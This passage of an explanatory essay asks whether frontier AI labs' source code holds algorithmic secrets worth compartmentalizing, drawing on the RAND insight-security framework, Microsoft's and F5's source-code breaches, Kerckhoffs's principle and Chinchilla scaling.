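# Whether AI developers' source code holds secrets worth compartmentalizing

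## What a frontier lab's code contains and what compartmentalizing it means

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its engineers keep its source code, the text that programmers write and computers execute, in repositories, which store the files together with the full history of their changes. The lab has to decide who may open which repository. For example, it must decide whether the programs that train the next model should be readable by an engineer who repairs the billing page, by a contractor, or by an AI coding assistant that works for either of them.

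A company can let all its engineers read its code, a policy called inner source because open-source projects give everyone the same freedom. OpenAI partly followed this approach. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, it kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository whose readers could see projects unrelated to their jobs. The company says much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict access controls. The opposite policy is compartmentalization, which divides information so that each person can reach only the part their work requires. Which policy is better depends on what the code contains, and a lab's code contains many different things.

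### From raw data to a product

Developers of fully open models publish lists of their repositories, which the leading labs do not. The work is similar enough that these lists give a fair idea of the kinds of code a leading lab has, though not of the scale. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen main repositories behind a pair of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS.

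Data processing code comes first. It gathers text, images and audio, removes duplicates, junk and material that the developer isn't allowed to use, and converts the rest into tokens, the small numbered units that a model takes as input. The Apertus team converts its images and audio once, before training starts, and reuses the result in later runs.

Architecture code defines how many layers a model has, what each layer computes and how information passes between them. Small changes to this code can have large effects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a new way to compress what a model retains from earlier text. DeepSeek estimates that, with an input of a million tokens, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed and 10% of the memory for earlier text. Some of the savings come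 from lower-precision arithmetic.

No single chip can train a model of this size, so a distributed training framework splits the model and the data across many chips and coordinates them. The Apertus team uses a modified copy of Megatron-LM, an open framework. The framework calls kernels, which are low-level routines that each carry out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. DeepSeek's engineers wrote one kernel that computes, communicates with other chips and moves data in memory at the same time, whereas simpler code would leave the chip idle between steps.

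Configuration files contain few instructions and mostly hold numbers that set how fast the model should learn, how large it should be, and what share of the training data should come from each source. They specify the training recipe, which is the combination of techniques, settings and data choices behind a particular model. A model usually goes through several stages of training, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model, gives each stage its own recipe. The settings can be separated from the software that applies them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained on AMD chips, lists training configurations, data mixtures and training code as separate items in its release.

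DeepSeek's report contains a small example of a setting. The architecture it describes keeps training stable by repeatedly rescaling the columns and rows of a certain matrix until each adds up to one. The procedure is decades old, and the engineers chose to repeat it 20 times, which they call a practical value. That number would fit on one line of a configuration file, but a rival who knew everything else about the design might still have to run experiments to learn whether five repetitions would be enough.

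Post-training follows training on bulk data and makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An environment is the setting for such a task, for instance a simulated computer with a broken program on it, and a grader is the code that scores the attempt. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models this way in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to imitate all of them. Evaluation code tests the model during and after training, and four of the fourteen Apertus repositories contain little else.

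The remaining code delivers the model to customers. Serving code runs the trained model on users' requests as cheaply and quickly as possible. DeepSeek's serving code saves intermediate results to disk so that it doesn't have to repeat computation for requests that begin with the same text. Safeguards and monitoring code screens requests and answers, blocks some of them, and flags patterns of misuse. Product applications are the website, the phone app, and the billing system. Client tools are programs that customers install on their own machines, such as a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Customers have to receive these tools in some form, which limits how secret the code can be.

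### Weights, datasets and credentials

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Code produces them, but they are not code themselves, and labs store them in separate files. They are also much larger than the code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A 50,000-line training pipeline, at forty characters a line, takes up two megabytes.

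The two also differ in what a thief can do with them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organization RAND, point out that stolen weights are a working model that can be run as is. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve one model after another. The two overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

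Datasets are also distinct from code. The program that filters web pages belongs in a repository, but the trillions of tokens that pass the filter are stored separately.

Credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys, should not be in a repository, but engineers leave them there by accident. The experts the RAND team consulted judged that even amateurs could use exposed credentials to break in. This harm differs from the harm of losing code, because a lab can replace a leaked password the day it discovers the leak but has no way to replace a leaked method.

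### Two reasons to keep code secret

People who argue over whether a lab's code is "secret" often mean different things by the word.

Code can be secret because its disclosure would help someone break in or would reveal a method. An attacker who reads the program that checks users' passwords may find a mistake in it and exploit it. If the training framework contains a trick that halves the cost of a training run, a competitor who reads it can halve its own costs without accessing the lab's computers again.

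If a lab is worried about a break-in, it can find and fix the mistake in its code that would allow one, and could then publish the code at little risk. This doesn't work for protecting a method, because there is no mistake to fix, and the better the code works, the more a rival gains from reading it.

So a company can say, without contradicting itself, that its security does not depend on secret code and that its code holds valuable secrets. Microsoft (2020) said the first after intruders had viewed its source code. Microsoft also warns investors in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that disclosure could help competitors copy its products, and adds that disclosure raises security risks as well.

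Some sensitive code doesn't fit neatly under either the commercial worry or the security worry. Someone who reads the rules by which a safeguard blocks requests may learn how to word a request that gets through. This is closer to the security worry because it helps the reader defeat a defence, though it isn't a break-in in the ordinary sense and doesn't give a rival a better model.

### Permission to read and permission to change

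Read permission lets a person view and copy code, and write permission lets them change it. Someone with write permission could therefore plant a hidden flaw in a product or spoil a training run. A company can restrict write permission much more tightly than read permission, as open-source projects do when they let anyone read their code but have a handful of maintainers decide what goes into it.

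Sabotage and copying call for different controls. Requiring a second engineer to approve every change is a good defence against sabotage but does not prevent copying. Limits on who can read code do little to stop a trusted insider from slipping something harmful into code he works on every day. Intruders at Microsoft used an account that could view code but not modify it. That restriction guards against tampering, but it does not help a company that needs to keep the methods in its code secret.

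The dispute over compartmentalizing code is mostly about who can read it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise focus almost entirely on confidentiality and discuss tampering only where it is relevant to confidentiality.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

A "method" is a vague thing to protect, and the RAND report makes the most careful attempt to define it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

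They sort insights into three categories, and each has famous public examples.

- Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before and during its main training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one. Earlier designs worked through a text one step after another; the transformer relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.
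- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then steers the original model toward answers that score well.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks the draft, which can take less time than having the large model write every word itself.

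Only a few people once knew each of these, but they are no longer secret. An algorithmic secret is an insight that rivals do not yet have, so a few lines of code that are secret one year can be common knowledge the next.

The categories of insight match the kinds of code only roughly. Architecture, training frameworks and recipes mostly contain training insights, environments and graders contain post-training ones, and serving code contains the rest. But a fast kernel can speed up both training and serving. The RAND report puts scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, under inference in its main text but under post-training in an appendix. This matters in practice because a coding assistant on a customer's laptop may contain an insight even though it looks like an ordinary product.

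Insights can also exist outside the code, where restricting access to the repository doesn't protect them. The same training recipe can be in a configuration file in the repository, in an internal document and in its developers' memories.

### Compartments and enclaves

In the RAND account, compartmentalization is meant to limit how much an attacker obtains from any single break-in and to reduce the number of people who know everything. A lab might separate architecture research from data processing, or early prototypes from the systems that serve customers. The report grades the strictness of such measures on five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a class of attacker. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a leading state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation.

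The report illustrates the levels with an invented case. A lab's training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computation a model needs. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, must know how the recipe responds to different mixtures of data so she can decide which data to collect next.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the complete recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company has sound passwords and encrypted systems, but any employee's account can still open the recipe. At ISL2 her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. She doesn't need the recipe itself and never sees it. This arrangement depends on managers' good sense, but at ISL3 software enforces it. The compartment has a codeword and a list of authorized people, and the system logs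 what crosses the boundary. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5 the two teams work in separate buildings, Dr. Chen does not know who is on the other team, and the summary reaches her on a storage device that two people handle together.

The case illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that a real lab could divide its work so neatly, because it assumes that a summary is enough, and sometimes the person who asks needs the recipe.

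A segregated enclave is a separate environment for the most sensitive work, with its own repositories, machines and access list. It is a stronger measure than hiding a folder in a shared repository, because the folder's contents may still pass through shared build machines, search indexes and backups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show restricted material to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Inside an enclave, the lab would have to run such tools separately or do without them. An enclave does not require the separate buildings of ISL5, though the lab could add them.

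In the RAND framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights to compartmentalize, and opinions differ on which ones deserve protection.

### Three positions

One view, represented by Microsoft, is that a company should build its products to withstand an attacker who has already read the code, so letting its own engineers read it adds little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced another view, that a frontier lab's training code contains methods of enormous value to a rival, and that reading the code is enough to steal them. A third view is that restricting code protects little, because such methods either soon spread through publications, job changes and independent discovery, or don't work for anyone who lacks the tacit knowledge (unwritten skill) to use them.

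Microsoft and Amodei can both be right, because Microsoft is talking about break-ins and Amodei about methods. The sharper disagreement is over how long it takes rivals to obtain a valuable method, and how much of it they could use with only the code.

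## Microsoft's case that security should not depend on secret code

In December 2020 and again in March 2022, Microsoft told customers that intruders had read its source code. Both times it said this did not put anyone at greater risk.

### What the intruders took

In 2020 spies hid malicious code in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter the networks of SolarWinds customers, including Microsoft. On 31 December Microsoft reported that the intruders had viewed code in some of its repositories.

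Microsoft gave more detail in February 2021, after finishing its investigation. The intruders opened their first file in late November and lost access when the company secured the accounts, though they kept trying to get back in until early January. They looked at only a few files, found through searches, in nearly all the repositories they reached. They accessed more in a small number of repositories, and in some cases downloaded code. These repositories contained small parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including some of its security and identity code. They also contained small parts of Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices, and of the email server Exchange. The intruders didn't get the complete code of any product.

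The intruders' search terms suggested they were mainly looking for "secrets", the programmers' word for credentials. Microsoft forbids engineers to put credentials in code and runs automated tools to catch violations. After the break-in it checked the repositories again, including old branches, and found no live production credentials. The old branches mattered because a password deleted from a file can still be read in earlier versions of it.

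The other theft was much more public. In March 2022 Lapsus$, an extortion group that often announced its break-ins on social media, published an archive of Microsoft code. Digital Trends put the archive at 9 gigabytes, with code from 250 projects, and the total stolen at 37 gigabytes. Lapsus$ claimed to have 90% of the code for the search engine Bing and 45% of the code for Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. The archive did not include code for Windows or Office. Microsoft found that the group had taken over a single account with limited access. Its staff were already investigating that account when Lapsus$ boasted of the theft, and they stopped the theft partway through.

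In 2020 Microsoft attributed its calm to its "inner source" policy, which lets engineers read other teams' code. An engineer whose program fails when it calls another team's service can open that team's code to find out why. Because so many people can read the code, the company has to plan for one of them being an impostor. Its threat models, or working assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, therefore start from an attacker who already has the code. "We do not rely on the secrecy of source code", the company wrote, and so viewing code "isn't tied to elevation of risk". It repeated both points in 2022 in almost the same words.

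Microsoft's policy is to design its products to be safe even if their code is known, and it predicts that reading the code therefore adds no risk. A company can follow such a policy faithfully and still be wrong about the risk if its products contain mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### The rule in cryptography

The policy comes from a rule in Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a military cipher. Kerckhoffs wrote that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme, but army commanders can't, because they can't change their arrangements at will and must not carry papers that would help an enemy read their messages.

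His second requirement is that the system must not need secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks or machines that people use to encipher a message. The key is separate, and is the word or number that sets the system for a particular group of correspondents. It has to stay secret, and his third requirement is that the correspondents can remember it without notes and change it when they like.

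Kerckhoffs's argument was mostly about how many people must share a secret. Even if junior staff are honest, he argued, when too many people hold a secret system, the enemy may capture it in any battle that one of them fights in. He called the need for secrecy the main defect of the ciphers of his day. It limited them to commanders-in-chief, whereas one leading general wanted every column and outpost to have a cipher. Kerckhoffs thought that an Austrian colonel had apparently made one old device, the grille, impossible to decipher, but he still rejected it for use in war because it depended on secrecy.

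He also wanted the ministry of war to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools, because he thought officers who had studied code-breaking would make fewer of the mistakes that reveal the keys of even the best ciphers.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave the idea a mathematical form. He described a secrecy system as a family of transformations, each of which turns a message M into a coded message E:

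E = T_i M

The key is the index i, which picks one transformation from the family. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability of each key. The enemy lacks only the i that the sender picked. If the family has only one transformation, an enemy can read the message as easily as the intended recipient.

Shannon expected readers to object that real enemies often don't know which system they face. He replied that one can treat this ignorance as part of the key. An enemy who can't tell which of three types of cipher a sender uses has at most three times as many possibilities to consider as the largest of the three would give him. The key of a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another, already has 26! possible values, or about 4 × 10^26, so hiding the type of cipher adds very little. Shannon also defended the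 assumption that the enemy knows the system as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since one has to expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

The opposite practice is called "security through obscurity". According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the rules of Kerckhoffs and Shannon remain among the main design principles of modern ciphers.

Assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works doesn't make the cipher strong. A substitution cipher keeps all of its secrecy in the key, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine the solution. Designers are right to assume an informed enemy, but somebody still has to test whether a cipher or a Microsoft product can withstand one.

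### Why the rule suits software

In software, the source code corresponds to Kerckhoffs's tables and machines, and passwords and digital keys correspond to his key. A well-designed login program stores passwords only in scrambled form, limits the number of guesses and asks for a second code from the user's phone. An attacker who reads its source code learns these rules but not anyone's password. A badly designed program might accept a maintenance password written into the code, and anyone who read the code could then enter every account.

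Kerckhoffs's argument about numbers applies to a company with thousands of engineers. In both 2020 and 2022, attackers needed only one account to read Microsoft's code. Lapsus$ also advertised for employees who would sell their credentials and approve its login prompts, and it paid people who worked for its targets' suppliers. Its members called help desks and posed as staff who needed a password reset. A company whose safety depends on secret code needs every engineer, and everyone who can reset an engineer's password, to resist such bribes and deception.

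Outsiders can also learn a lot about a program without stealing its source code. Customers usually receive a compiled version, in which software has translated the source into instructions for the processor. The translation drops the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose, but it preserves what the program does, including its mistakes. Specialists can reverse engineer the program, working back from the instructions to an approximation of the source. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* (2021) noted that people regularly do this to Microsoft's programs. Microsoft (2005) also told its investors that it licensed portions of its source code to a number of other parties, who didn't need to reverse engineer those portions.

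Finally, a company can't make leaked code secret again. Replacing a large product such as Exchange would take years, and many customers would keep running the old version in the meantime. Secrecy is therefore a poor basis for security, because a company can lose it all at once.

Jake Williams, president of the security company Rendition Infosec, defended Microsoft on these grounds in Dark Reading. He said that many software vendors rely on keeping their code secret, but that Microsoft worked hard to write secure software at the time of Windows Vista and designed that system assuming its code might one day become public. If such an effort succeeds, publication alone should not lead anyone to new flaws. The article added that most organizations could not copy Microsoft's approach because reworking their existing code would be too much trouble. This suggests that an ordinary company that quotes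 Microsoft's statement without having done the same work is deceiving itself about its own security.

Even for Microsoft, the argument does not fully cover services that run only on the company's own servers. Reverse engineering requires a copy of the program, and customers never get a copy of these services. The parts of Azure and Bing that the intruders took probably include a good deal of such code. Microsoft is right to plan for its theft or leak, but as long as the code stays secret, the secrecy does slow attackers down.

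A few experts can examine a cipher completely, but nobody can do that for a large product with millions of lines of code, so some of its flaws will be unknown to both the company and its attackers. Those flaws are quicker to find in source code than in compiled instructions. Dark Reading also pointed out that viewing the code could help attackers write rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep inside a system.

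Microsoft's warnings to investors about source code leaks have become firmer. In 2005 it wrote that a leak "could also increase" security risks, and the *Risk Factors* of a more recent filing leave out the "could". Lawyers write such passages to cover every eventuality, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Microsoft's engineers think, but they are still hard to reconcile with the prediction that viewing code adds no risk.

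### Passwords in the code

The first statement drew an objection from Andrew Fife, a vice president at the security company Cycode. In a post that Dark Reading quoted, he argued that developers commonly write passwords and keys into their code because they assume that only colleagues will see it. He wrote that it would be "far more reassuring" if Microsoft addressed whether the code that the intruders saw had contained any. Microsoft reported in its February update that the code had contained no live credentials.

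The Lapsus$ leak let outsiders examine Microsoft's code. GitGuardian, which sells tools that search code for credentials, scanned the leaked files and found 376 secrets, although it thought the code showed "a clear focus on security". This doesn't contradict Microsoft's 2021 report, which concerned a different break-in and covered only live production credentials. A scanner flags text that looks like a key, so some of the 376 may have expired or belonged to test systems.

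The 376 secrets found in Microsoft's code are few compared with other companies' leaks. GitGuardian found 6,695 secrets in the code that Lapsus$ stole from Samsung and over 6,000 in an earlier leak from the streaming service Twitch. The Samsung leak was larger than Microsoft's, at nearly 200 gigabytes. If each scan covered the whole leak, the rate was about 33 secrets per gigabyte for Samsung and 10 for Microsoft. Microsoft's ban on credentials in code seems to have helped, though it did not work perfectly. TechSpot's *Microsoft employees accidentally exposed login credentials for important internal systems* describes another lapse. In it, the security researcher Mossab Hussein says that companies find it increasingly hard to spot such leaks in time.

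Attackers search code for passwords and keys. Microsoft reported that Lapsus$, once inside a network, searched repositories, document stores and chat channels for the passwords of accounts with greater privileges. NCC Group, a security firm that responded to some of the Lapsus$ break-ins, saw the attackers copy whole repositories and extract the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another.

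Passwords in source code are a real danger, but they aren't an argument against Kerckhoffs's principle. Putting a password there violates the principle, like leaving the key inside the cipher machine, and the remedy is to remove the password and change it. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but he doubted that people would change them in time. He called this ability a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on during a long campaign. Companies have a similar problem, because they usually change a stolen password only after they notice the theft.

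In the most serious case at Microsoft, the attackers used credentials to reach the code. Microsoft later told investors that the attack began in late November 2023 with a password spray, in which attackers try a few likely passwords on many accounts. This got them into an old test account, and from there they reached company email. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. In March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group was using information from the stolen email to break into source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use secrets it had found, some of which customers and Microsoft had emailed to each other. Some of its activity, such as password sprays, increased as much as tenfold from January to February.

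The US government responded to the theft of credentials with an emergency directive, which CSIAC's *ED 24-02* summarizes. The directive warned that Midnight Blizzard was using login details from stolen email to try to enter the systems of Microsoft's customers. Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

All of this is consistent with Microsoft's view that code matters less to an attacker than credentials do, but it isn't strong support for that view. Microsoft did not name the repositories the group entered, and it warned that the group might be using stolen information to build "a picture of areas to attack". It also did not repeat in the March update its claim that reading code adds no risk.

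### The theft from F5

The prediction looks weaker in the case of F5, a company whose BIG-IP products distribute, filter and inspect traffic at the edge of an organization's network. On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that hackers working for a state had gained long-term access to the systems where its engineers develop BIG-IP and store their technical notes. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the hackers took parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

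The Justice Department allowed F5 to delay its announcement, so the public did not learn of the theft until 15 October. F5 said then that it had no evidence that the hackers had altered its code, and that it knew of no attacks using its undisclosed flaws. It also said that none of the undisclosed flaws it knew about was critical or allowed remote code execution.

On the same day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency directive. CISA wrote that the source code could give the hackers "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software", as quoted in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) by FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. The hackers could study the code as text and as it ran, find flaws F5 did not know about, and build attacks to exploit them. CISA called this an imminent threat to federal networks. FedRAMP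 gave providers one week to install F5's patches, deal with any control panels open to the internet and disconnect devices F5 no longer supported. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that agencies in Britain also issued alerts.

So CISA believes that reading source code helps an attacker, contrary to Microsoft's prediction. But the agency has good reason to err on the side of caution, and F5's products may not be as well prepared for exposure as Microsoft's. CISA was also responding to the loss of code and flaw records together, so its response doesn't show how much of the danger came from the code. The flaw records may well have mattered more. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted 44 newly listed flaws in F5's security update that October. If the stolen files described any of them, the hackers knew about those flaws before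 customers could install a patch.

One of F5's flaws shows how hard it is to trace an attack back to a stolen file. F5 published it on 15 October as a flaw that could only interrupt a device's service. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that in March 2026 F5 announced that an attacker could use it to run code on the device without logging in, and raised its severity to 9.8 out of 10. CISA warned that attackers were already exploiting the flaw this way, and the Dutch cybersecurity centre had seen such attacks.

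The same article links the hackers who stole F5's code to China and says they were in its network for at least 12 months, but does not connect them to these attacks. Those hackers could have read about the flaw in F5's records or worked out its full effect from the source. Someone else could have compared the patched program with the old one to see what F5 had changed. F5's own engineers had the source and understood the flaw well enough to fix it but underestimated it for five months, so having the code doesn't make everything in it obvious. The October patch worked, and customers who installed it quickly may have escaped harm.

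A thief with a working password can log in at once. A thief with a company's notes on an unpatched flaw knows where to attack but still has to write the attack. A thief with only the source code must first find a flaw, and may never find one he can use. The company can cancel a stolen password itself, but after it patches a flaw it has to wait for customers to install the patch. If its source code is stolen, the best it can do is try to find the flaws before the thief does. So even a company that accepts everything Microsoft says should restrict access to its records of unfixed flaws. Until the patch is out, such a record is closer to Kerckhoffs's key than to his machine, because safety depends on keeping it secret.

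### Whether AI changes the answer

Microsoft made both statements before AI models could do much of the work of searching code for flaws. If that search comes to take little effort, keeping source code secret could become more or less valuable, depending on how well the models analyze compiled programs compared with source code.

If an expert would find a flaw in 10 days from the source code and in 40 days from the compiled program, keeping the source secret delays the expert by 30 days. If AI makes both searches ten times faster, they take 1 day and 4 days, and the delay shrinks to 3 days. If AI makes only the source code search ten times faster, the searches take 1 day and 40 days, and the delay grows to 39 days.

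If models learn to read compiled programs nearly as well as source code, Microsoft's case becomes stronger for any product that customers install, since everyone who has the product has something almost as useful as its source. If models remain much better with source, companies have a reason to stop publishing code that is now open. That would help only partly, because people would keep the copies they have already downloaded, and new versions usually reuse much of the old code. The project would also lose the outsiders who search its code and report what they find.

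When code runs only on a company's servers, outsiders have no copy of the program to give to a model. They can only send requests and study the answers. Stealing the source would let them use a model to search it for security flaws, so theft becomes more damaging as models improve.

The company already has the source and can run the same models on it first. In the example where AI helps only with source code, the company could find in one day a flaw that would take outsiders 40 days. It benefits only if it then fixes the flaw and its customers install the fix, and the BIG-IP case suggests that many customers would be slow to do so. Kerckhoffs's rule allows this use of secrecy, because it means that a designer shouldn't depend on a secret system, not that anyone must publish one. A company can design a product as if its code were known and still keep the code private to gain time.

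Microsoft's prediction is weaker than its policy here. A thief who copied a large repository used to need skilled people to go through it. Good models would reduce that need, including for thieves who could never have hired such people.

### Customers and competitors

Microsoft's 2020 and 2022 statements about reading code all concerned the safety of its products and their users. Kerckhoffs's rule has a similar limit, which he stated openly. He would have let neighbouring countries copy the army's method and adopt it if it suited them. This makes sense for an army because its own messages stay just as safe when a neighbour enciphers the same way.

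A company may lose customers to a rival that adopts its methods, even if its own products resist attack well. In its 2005 report, Microsoft called source code "the most significant asset we own" and said it took significant measures to keep large portions of it secret. It feared losing legal protection for trade secrets if the code leaked. Someone trying to build a better search engine could have studied the leaked Bing code for ideas without attacking any Bing users, and Microsoft's assurance to customers would still have been correct. A frontier lab's training code is an even clearer case. Customers don't run it, so most of the harm from a leak would probably come from what a competitor learned.

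## The case that lab code carries valuable algorithmic secrets

In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Dario Amodei said he wanted the US government to help against industrial espionage. He said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", referring to algorithmic secrets that spies might want, according to the think tank's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets and thought they might be succeeding.

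Amodei gave no example and did not explain the figure, and he had a reason to pick a large one because he was asking for help. Outsiders can't check what a lab's secrets are worth today, but they can check whether a few lines of code could be worth that much, because labs have published some of their best methods and researchers have measured the gains.

### Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 forecast

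Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at greater length in "Lock Down the Labs", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger, and possibly a hundred times.

He estimated that better methods let labs get about three times as much out of the same amount of computation each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods equals about a tenfold lead in computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundredfold. He guessed that US export controls on chips might triple the cost of computation for Chinese labs. By his figures, leaking one year's progress would cancel the effect of those controls.

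The 10 to 100 figure therefore depends on his expectation that American labs would stay years ahead if they kept their secrets. He acknowledged that until a couple of years earlier, labs had published nearly everything, and any company with enough money could train a fairly good model. But he argued that the leading labs had since stopped publishing and that universities now contributed little, so new methods would stay inside the few companies that found them.

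Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was so poor that a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, though probably only dozens at any one lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. He thought a lab could vet and monitor a group of that size. He cited quantitative trading firms as a model, because they keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

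*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) tries to estimate how large these secrets are. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Dean imagines ranking everything a lab has learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text or code. A lab fails his test if a thief gets more than one of those kilobytes, which is about 25 lines of code at forty characters a line. He writes that stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing a frontier model's weights, but he puts the weights at two terabytes, which is two billion times larger than one kilobyte.

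Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get something important stolen. In his scenario, the number of people with access grows to about 2,000 in 2026, then falls to about 200 during 2027 as the labs divide up their staff and automate research. He thought at least one of those 200 would likely still be a spy or acting under coercion. These numbers are informed guesses, based partly on anonymous polls at security workshops, and Dean presents them as uncertain.

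### How a few lines can be worth $100 million

Suppose a training run costs C, and a new method has a compute multiplier of m, meaning that the run needs m times less computation than before. The run now costs C/m, so the saving is

C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

If m is 1.25 and C is $500 million, the method cuts the cost of the run to $400 million, saving $100 million. These figures are illustrative, but neither is far-fetched. Amodei told the CFR audience that the industry was getting to models that cost $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion to train.

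The amount a more efficient training method saves depends heavily on the cost of the run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research. A method that made training 1.25 times as efficient would have saved about $1.1 million on that run. The same few lines of code can save $100 million for a company with a much more expensive run.

Instead of saving the money, a lab can spend the full $500 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $625 million. Amodei has described the industry as doing this. By his account, the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and companies respond by spending more because a smarter model is worth more to them.

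The formula covers only the cost of a successful training run. A method that prevents a large run from failing halfway could save most of the cost of that run without making a successful one any cheaper. A method that cuts the cost of serving customers by a fifth saves $100 million a year for a lab that spends $500 million a year on serving them.

### Two numbers in a configuration file

The best public example of a small change with a large measured gain is Chinchilla scaling, which concerns how to divide a training budget between the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers at Google's DeepMind published it in 2022. They described a model's error in predicting text, the loss L, with this formula:

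L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. But a run takes roughly 6 × N × D computation, so a lab with a fixed computing budget must halve the model to double the data. The division is best when moving a little of the budget either way wouldn't reduce the total error.

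In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei advised putting most of any extra computation into a larger model. DeepMind's team found that the model and the data should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with a hundred times as much computation should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. DeepMind demonstrated this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

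Switching from the old advice to the new can mean changing just two numbers in a configuration file. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that following the new advice cuts the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. On a $500 million run, that would save between $250 million and $375 million.

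The numbers are short, but nearly all the work went into finding them. DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models to learn the right proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced OpenAI's error to three causes: its experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used the same warm-up period at the start of every run. A capable team had followed a reasonable procedure and still got the answer wrong. A rival who copied DeepMind's two numbers would have avoided the mistake without running the experiments that exposed it.

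Gundlach and colleagues describe another case in which a setting matters about as much as a named invention. For years researchers believed that SGD, an old optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), was inherently worse for transformers than a newer one called Adam. A 2025 study found that SGD performs almost as well as Adam with the right settings. Yet Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to make SGD work on larger models when training used more than 128 examples at a time.

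Amodei's remark therefore plausibly describes what can happen. But DeepMind made its discovery public, so the example doesn't show that any lab is keeping a similar one secret now.

### Why a method can be worth more than a model

A company that trains several models can use a stolen method on all of them. If the multiplier of 1.25 works on runs of $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, it saves $700 million in total, provided no better method has replaced it by the third run.

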